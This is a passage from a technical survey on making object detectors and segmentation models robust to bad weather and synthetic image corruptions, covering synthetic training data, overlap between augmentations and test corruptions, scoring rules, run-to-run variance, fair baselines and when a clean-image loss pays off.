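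Experiments that add synthetic images to clear ones show little or no loss in clear weather. Shapiro and colleagues' segmentation model lost 0.4 points with the crude effects and improved with the full set. Fine-tuning on bad weather alone, after training on clear images, falls between adding and replacing. Halder and colleagues' PSPNet lost 1.8 points this way, while their Faster R-CNN gained 0.6. None of these experiments compares adding with replacing while keeping everything else fixed, so the exact loss from replacing clear images is unknown.

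Rothmeier and colleagues trained four detectors, always on 1,024 images. Half were clear photographs, and the other half were either more clear photographs or Midjourney images of one kind of weather. They could also draw simple rain, snow or fog over the second half. They report that the Midjourney images significantly improved detection in harsh weather. Because the total stayed the same, a larger training set can't explain the improvement, as it might in studies that simply add images.

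### When real bad-weather labels are available

Real photographs of bad weather were better training data than any synthetic substitute that Gupta and colleagues tested. They trained YOLOv5 on BDD100K with either real bad-weather images or weather generated by a physical model, a CycleGAN or style transfer, then tested it on DAWN, a separate set of real photographs in severe weather. Removing the weather from test images before detection gave the worst results, so it is not a good alternative to training on bad weather.

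Pretraining on synthetic weather might help when there are only a few real images. Mohamed and Huang tested this by fine-tuning their detectors on real fog from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. A detector trained on the real fog alone scored 25.5 AP, while those pretrained on synthetic Waymo fog scored 24.5 and 24.9. With a learning rate ten times higher, the pretrained detectors' scores rose to 25.7 and 26.1, and pretraining on the older Multifog KITTI reached 26.7.

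Mohamed and Huang conclude that pretraining on synthetic fog is useful if fine-tuning uses a high learning rate, but their evidence is weak. They chose the best learning rate for the pretrained detectors using the test images, of which there were only about 170, and left the baseline at the default rate. They also didn't pretrain a detector on clear Waymo images for comparison, so the fog itself may have contributed nothing. Because the pretrained detectors needed such a high learning rate, they may have improved partly by unlearning the synthetic fog.

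*LiDSeg* (2026) applies the same two steps to segmentation. A small network first learns from synthetic pairs of clear and bad-weather images, with an extra decoder that reconstructs the clear one. It then drops that decoder and trains on ACDC's labeled images of real bad weather. It scores 75.1 mIoU on the ACDC test set, about the same as the much heavier HRNet-W48 trained on the same labels (75.0). Night remains its hardest condition.

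That is a good result for a camera with little computing power. With a larger computer, the backbone matters more than the weather in the training set. DINOv2 with Rein did better than *LiDSeg* on ACDC after fine-tuning only on clear Cityscapes images. A builder who can run such a model should start with one, add crude night effects, and spend any remaining budget on labelling real photographs from the conditions in which the model still fails.

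## Judging whether a gain is real and worth its cost

Most gains from these training methods are a few points of AP or mIoU. A gain of that size may reflect a better model, or it may come from a test that resembles the training images, a favourable way of scoring, a lucky training run or a weak baseline. A reader can check for most of these other causes in a paper's tables before deciding whether the gain justifies a loss on clean images.

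### Overlap between augmentations and test corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much a classifier's gain depends on augmentations that resemble the test corruptions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of simple operation, then tested them on motion blur, which none of the networks had seen. Colour changes didn't help. Geometric operations such as shifts helped a lot, because the training code overlaid several shifted copies of each image, and the result looks much like blur.

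To measure resemblance, they use a classifier trained with only default augmentation. They record how far a transformation $t$ moves the features $\hat f$ of its last hidden layer, averaged over a sample of images. The distance between a set of augmentations and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of many sampled augmentations $a$:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],\qquad d=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

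They take the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a network needs only a few examples similar to a corruption to learn to handle it. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error under impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture.

Mintun and colleagues then tried all 512 subsets of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller (rank correlation above 0.6).

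If the gains come from training augmentations that resemble the test corruptions, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. To test this, the group made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 makes about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in percent. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images.

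| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C error | New set error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
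| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix tie on ImageNet-C, but on the new set AugMix keeps 60% of its gain while Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. Five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as architecture or extra data, show no consistent decline, so the new set isn't simply harder.

The new set is also flawed, because one of its corruptions, blue noise, is much like impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance measure fails for blue noise. Without blue noise and a checkerboard pattern that hides parts of the image, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian barely beat ordinary training (57.3 and 57.2 against 57.4). Blue noise also supplied a good part of the largest model's gain on the new set from CWFA, the feature perturbation for SegFormer.

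Overlap between training and test corruptions inflates segmentation results too. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues fine-tuned a SegFormer-B0 on images with Gaussian noise. Its mean score over all sixteen corruptions was 9.2 points higher than that of a B0 given the same extra fine-tuning on clean images. Leaving Gaussian noise out of the mean, as the usual rule requires, reduces the gain only to 7.4 points. Leaving out the other three kinds of noise as well reduces it to 2.0.

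So the test has to exclude the whole family of corruptions that the training corruption belongs to, not just the training corruption itself. The detection benchmark's four validation corruptions give little protection against this overlap, because they come from ImageNet-C's validation set, and Mintun and colleagues point out that those resemble the test corruptions. For example, tuning on speckle noise is more or less the same as tuning on shot noise, which is one of the test corruptions.

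### Which corruptions and severities count

Papers that report "performance under corruption" often calculate it from different corruptions and severities. Michaelis and colleagues use fifteen corruptions at all five severities. Most papers on the segmentation version of Cityscapes-C use sixteen and leave out the two harshest noise levels. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) applies the fifteen detection corruptions to segmentation at severity 3 only, which creates a third version of Cityscapes-C whose results can't be compared with those from the other two. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses the worst corruption at severity 3, and Wei and colleagues tested Rein only at severity 5.

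These choices can reverse a result. Suppose that further training turns model A into model B, which is better under heavy noise but slightly worse under blur. The scores are invented.

| mIoU at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, noise | 60 | 45 | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Model B, noise | 58 | 48 | 38 | 30 | 22 |
| Model A, blur | 70 | 66 | 60 | 52 | 44 |
| Model B, blur | 67 | 62 | 55 | 46 | 37 |

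Five ways of summarising the same twenty numbers give these results:

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all severities | 44.3 | 46.3 | +2.0 |
| Same, without the two harshest noise levels | 51.7 | 50.7 | −1.0 |
| Mean at severity 3 | 45.0 | 46.5 | +1.5 |
| Mean at severity 5 | 24.0 | 29.5 | +5.5 |
| Worst corruption at severity 3 | 30.0 | 38.0 | +8.0 |

None of these rules is wrong, but the same training could appear to be a small loss or a large gain depending on which one a paper uses. If the paper includes a table of scores for every corruption, ideally at every severity, readers can apply the rule that suits their camera.

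AP tends to fall as a test set grows, so Michaelis and colleagues cut their clear, rainy and snowy sets to 725 images each. Comparing a large clear set with a small rainy one would make rain look less harmful than it is.

### Repeated runs and fair baselines

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed give different scores. If a method and its baseline have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their means is

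$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

Hamscher and colleagues trained each of their Cityscapes models three times. With sixteen styles per image, DeepLabv3+'s average score on trucks fell from 59.0 to 54.1. The standard deviations across the three runs were 8.1 and 5.2, which gives a standard error of 5.6 for the difference, so the fall could easily be chance. The score on motorcycles fell from 59.7 to 33.9 with a standard error of 0.9, so that loss is certainly real.

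The average over all classes (mIoU) varies less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for the ordinary model and 1.0 for the stylized one. With a single run of each, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. Many gains in this field are no bigger than that, so a one-point gain from one run is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

The baseline also needs the same amount of training. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues fine-tuned a finished SegFormer-B3 for 16,000 more steps with CWFA, and its mPC rose from 60.7 to 67.8. The same number of extra steps without CWFA raised it to 63.0, so CWFA accounts for only 4.8 of the 7.1 points gained. For B5, extra training without CWFA lowered the score slightly, so the effect of extra training on one model can't be used to correct the result for another.

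The experiments on combined stylized training lack this control, but those on Det-AdvProp include it.

A baseline can also lack ordinary augmentation. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, PSPNet scored 69.6 on clean Cityscapes images with AutoAugment but only 45.2 with RandAugment, which picks at random from much the same operations. The choice of operations alone is unlikely to explain a 24-point gap. More likely, the runs differed in something basic, such as cropping or resizing. The quickest safeguard is to compare the baseline's score on clean images with scores reported elsewhere for the same model. If the baseline is far lower, gains over it mean little.

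### Do synthetic scores predict real ones?

Even a carefully measured gain on synthetic corruptions may not help in real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues took many segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on both synthetic corruptions and ACDC's images of real bad weather. The table gives the correlations between the two sets of scores.

The last column translates each correlation $r$ into a chance of choosing correctly. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution, then two models picked at random would come out in the same order on both tests with probability

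$$P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Synthetic score | Real ACDC score | Correlation | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The synthetic mean is a useful guide, and so is synthetic snow, even though it doesn't look much like real snow. Synthetic fog is a poor guide to real fog, which synthetic frost predicts better. The brightness corruption was unlikely to be a good guide to performance at night because it makes images lighter, and none of the other fourteen corruptions directly imitates darkness.

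Agnihotri and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather because the synthetic mean is a reliable proxy. Their study compares different models, and newer, better models tend to score higher on everything, which is enough to produce a correlation. That correlation doesn't show that a training method which raises one score in a given model will also raise the other.

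In several experiments, gains on synthetic corruptions didn't carry over to real conditions. Most of the gains from *Suppress and Diversify* and from restoring early weights, two methods by Yang and colleagues, disappeared on ACDC. Synthetic tests can also understate a model's advantage. DINOv2 with Rein nearly tied with HGFormer on synthetic corruptions but was far ahead in real weather. The changes to attention by Guo and colleagues helped on both tests, so synthetic gains sometimes carry over, but a builder can't assume they will.

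Research on classifiers is divided in the same way. Mintun and colleagues cite two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real images. They suggest both could be right if robustness carries over only where the synthetic corruptions resemble the real ones.

There is even less evidence from real weather for detectors. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests its 61 detectors only on synthetic corruptions, and CWFA has no real-weather result either. Michaelis and colleagues tested real rain, snow and night, where stylized training helped by a point or less, but they left out real fog because BDD100K's validation set contains only 13 foggy images. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues relied on earlier claims that synthetic corruptions are a good indicator of real-world robustness.

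### When a loss on clean images pays off

Suppose that a method lowers the clean score by $L$ and raises the score on corrupted images by $G$, and that a share $q$ of the camera's images is corrupted. The average score then changes by

$$\Delta=-(1-q)\,L+q\,G$$

which is positive when

$$q>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

For combined stylized training on COCO, $L$ is 1.7 and $G$ is 2.2, so the method is worthwhile only if more than 44% of the images are corrupted, and few cameras produce that many. On Cityscapes, the same training is worthwhile from about 2%. The table adds other cases, including results for Mask R-CNN, which Michaelis and colleagues scored on its object outlines. The Cityscapes rows for SegFormer and Mask2Former use segmentation scores.

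| Method | Model and dataset | Clean | Corrupted | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined stylized | Faster R-CNN, COCO | −1.7 | +2.2 | 44% |
| Combined stylized | Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes | −0.1 | +5.0 | 2% |
| Combined stylized | Mask R-CNN, COCO | −1.3 | +2.1 | 38% |
| Combined stylized | Mask R-CNN, Cityscapes | −0.6 | +4.9 | 11% |
| Stylized only | Faster R-CNN, COCO | −14.8 | −4.1 | never |
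| Stylized only | Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes | −7.9 | +2.5 | 76% |
| CWFA | SegFormer-B5, Cityscapes | −0.2 | +2.6 | 7% |
| CWFA | SegFormer-B3, ADE20K | −0.8 | +0.8 | 50% |
| *Suppress and Diversify* | Mask2Former, Cityscapes | −2.0 | +6.3 | 24% |

The low percentages are imprecise. A clean loss of 0.1 points is well within the variation between runs, and Mask R-CNN breaks even on Cityscapes at 11%, compared with 2% for Faster R-CNN, which is nearly the same network. Either figure would justify the method for an outdoor camera. The 76% for stylized-only training has no practical use, since combined training does better on both clean and corrupted images.

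The formula is an approximation, first because AP over a mixed set of images isn't the weighted mean of the separate APs. AP ranks the boxes from all images together by confidence. Suppose a clean image has one object and one correct box at confidence 0.70, so its AP is 1. A corrupted image, also with one object, has a false box at 0.65 and a correct one at 0.60, so its AP is 0.5. The mean is 0.75, but the joint AP is 0.83 because the clean image's correct box ranks first. If the false box had a confidence of 0.90, the joint AP would be below 0.75. The joint AP therefore depends on how confident the detector is on corrupted images compared with clean ones, which the separate APs don't measure. mIoU has a similar problem because it adds up pixels over all images before dividing.

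The second reason is that mPC gives every corruption and severity the same weight, and no real camera does. If a builder knows roughly what the camera will meet, it's better to weight the conditions separately. With share $w_k$ for condition $k$ and a change in score $\Delta_k$,

$$\Delta=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

CWFA changes SegFormer-B5's score by −0.2 points on clean images, −4.2 under JPEG compression and +11.4 under impulse noise. If a camera's images are 50% clean, 30% compressed and 20% noisy, the average score rises by 0.9 points. With 40% compressed and 10% noisy, it falls by 0.6. Half the images are corrupted in both cases, and by the simple formula CWFA would be worth using in both.

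An average score doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. A missed pedestrian at night may matter far more than several missed parked cars at noon, and developers who think so should give night images more weight in the average than their share of the test set.

### Costs that averages hide

**Rare classes.** Cityscapes has 19 classes, so the 26-point loss on motorcycles lowers mIoU by only 1.4 points. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, the same loss would lower it by less than 0.2. The transformer that Hamscher and colleagues tested, SegFormer-B1, shows the same pattern as the convolutional network. With one style per image, it lost less than one point on roads but 14 on traffic lights and 20 on motorcycles. Hamscher and colleagues suggest this is partly because these classes are rare, and partly because bicycles and motorcycles are harder to tell apart without their textures.

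**Small objects.** COCO's scoring gives separate APs for small, medium and large objects, but robustness papers often leave them out. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* finds that these APs rise and fall together across detectors and bases its analysis on the overall AP. That is reasonable for ranking detectors, but it doesn't show whether a particular augmentation makes small-object detection worse.

A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of the boxes it gives a confidence of 0.8 are correct. AP doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If training halved every confidence, AP would stay the same, but software that ignores boxes below 0.5 would discard all of them. mIoU doesn't measure calibration either, since it counts only the top class for each pixel. A builder should therefore check how many correct boxes remain at the threshold the system will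 use, separately for clean and corrupted images.

CWFA adds almost nothing to training time, AugMix adds about half, and Det-AdvProp roughly triples it. None of these methods slows the finished model, so the extra training time matters much less to a team that trains once and deploys widely than to one that retrains every week. Methods that prepare images in advance also need extra disk space. Combined stylized training needs one extra copy of the dataset. The sensitivity-based method of Zheng and colleagues uses 24 operations at five strengths and would need up to 120 copies, so it alters the images during training instead.

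### Combining methods

The gains of different methods usually overlap, so adding them up overstates the benefit of combining the methods. The clearest numbers come from the classifiers of Mintun and colleagues. AugMix lowers the ImageNet-C error by 8.9 points on its own, but by only 5.6 when added to DeepAugment. On the dissimilar corruptions, its contribution falls from 5.3 points to 2.7. The combination is still worth using, since it is the best in their table on both sets of corruptions. The exact figures are uncertain because the networks with DeepAugment came from other researchers, who had trained them with different settings.

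In detection, Det-AdvProp and normalization perturbation each gave slightly more robustness when combined with image augmentation. But combining two methods that target the same weakness can add almost nothing, as with the two remedies for attention by Guo and colleagues.

In experiments by Mintun and colleagues, adding a few augmentations similar to a corruption lowered the error on it much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it. Training for another kind of corruption should therefore add little error on the others, at least in a classifier. This strengthens the case for trying different methods together, such as AugMix and CWFA.

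Gains may also shrink on a stronger model. The table shows the effect of CWFA on the six SegFormers. The third column divides the gain by the gap between the ordinary model's clean and corrupted scores, because a robust model has less left to gain. The last column uses the dissimilar corruptions.

| Model | Gain on Cityscapes-C | Share of gap closed | Gain on dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | 8.2 | 30% | 6.4 |
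| SegFormer-B1 | 8.9 | 35% | 6.5 |
| SegFormer-B2 | 8.4 | 37% | 7.3 |
| SegFormer-B3 | 7.5 | 37% | 5.7 |
| SegFormer-B4 | 3.6 | 21% | 6.3 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 2.6 | 17% | 5.1 |

The gain from CWFA drops sharply for the two largest models on the standard corruptions, and not only because they have less room to improve, but it hardly drops on the dissimilar set. Perhaps the large models already have much of the robustness that CWFA provides against standard corruptions, but not against dissimilar ones.

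However, Det-AdvProp helped large EfficientDets more than small ones, and *Suppress and Diversify* helped Mask2Former more than DeepLabv3+. So nobody can predict a method's gain on a modern backbone from its gain on ResNet-50. The question matters most for self-supervised backbones such as DINOv2, which Michaelis and colleagues, Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues didn't use. A sensible first experiment would be to add noise training to DINOv2 with Rein, since that model fails under heavy noise.

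To find out what a second method contributes, a builder needs to compare four models: one with neither method, one with each, and one with both. A builder who tests only the first and last can't tell whether a gain comes from one method or both.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the gain is in one group of corruptions | Training images resemble that group | Leave the whole group out of the average |
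| The paper gives only rPC or "the drop" | A lower clean score makes the ratio look better | Multiply rPC by the clean score to get mPC |
| The same baseline has a different score elsewhere | Other corruptions or severities, or different training | Recompute from the scores for each corruption |
| A gain of about one point from one run | Chance | Train both models at least three times |
| A baseline far below its usual clean score | Too little training or missing standard augmentation | Retrain it with the standard recipe and equal steps |
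| No test in real weather | Synthetic gains may not carry over | Test on ACDC or the builder's own photographs, by condition |
| No scores by class or object size | Rare classes or small objects may have got worse | Ask for class IoU and AP for small objects |
| Results only on an old backbone | The gain may shrink on a stronger one | Test with and without the method on the intended backbone |
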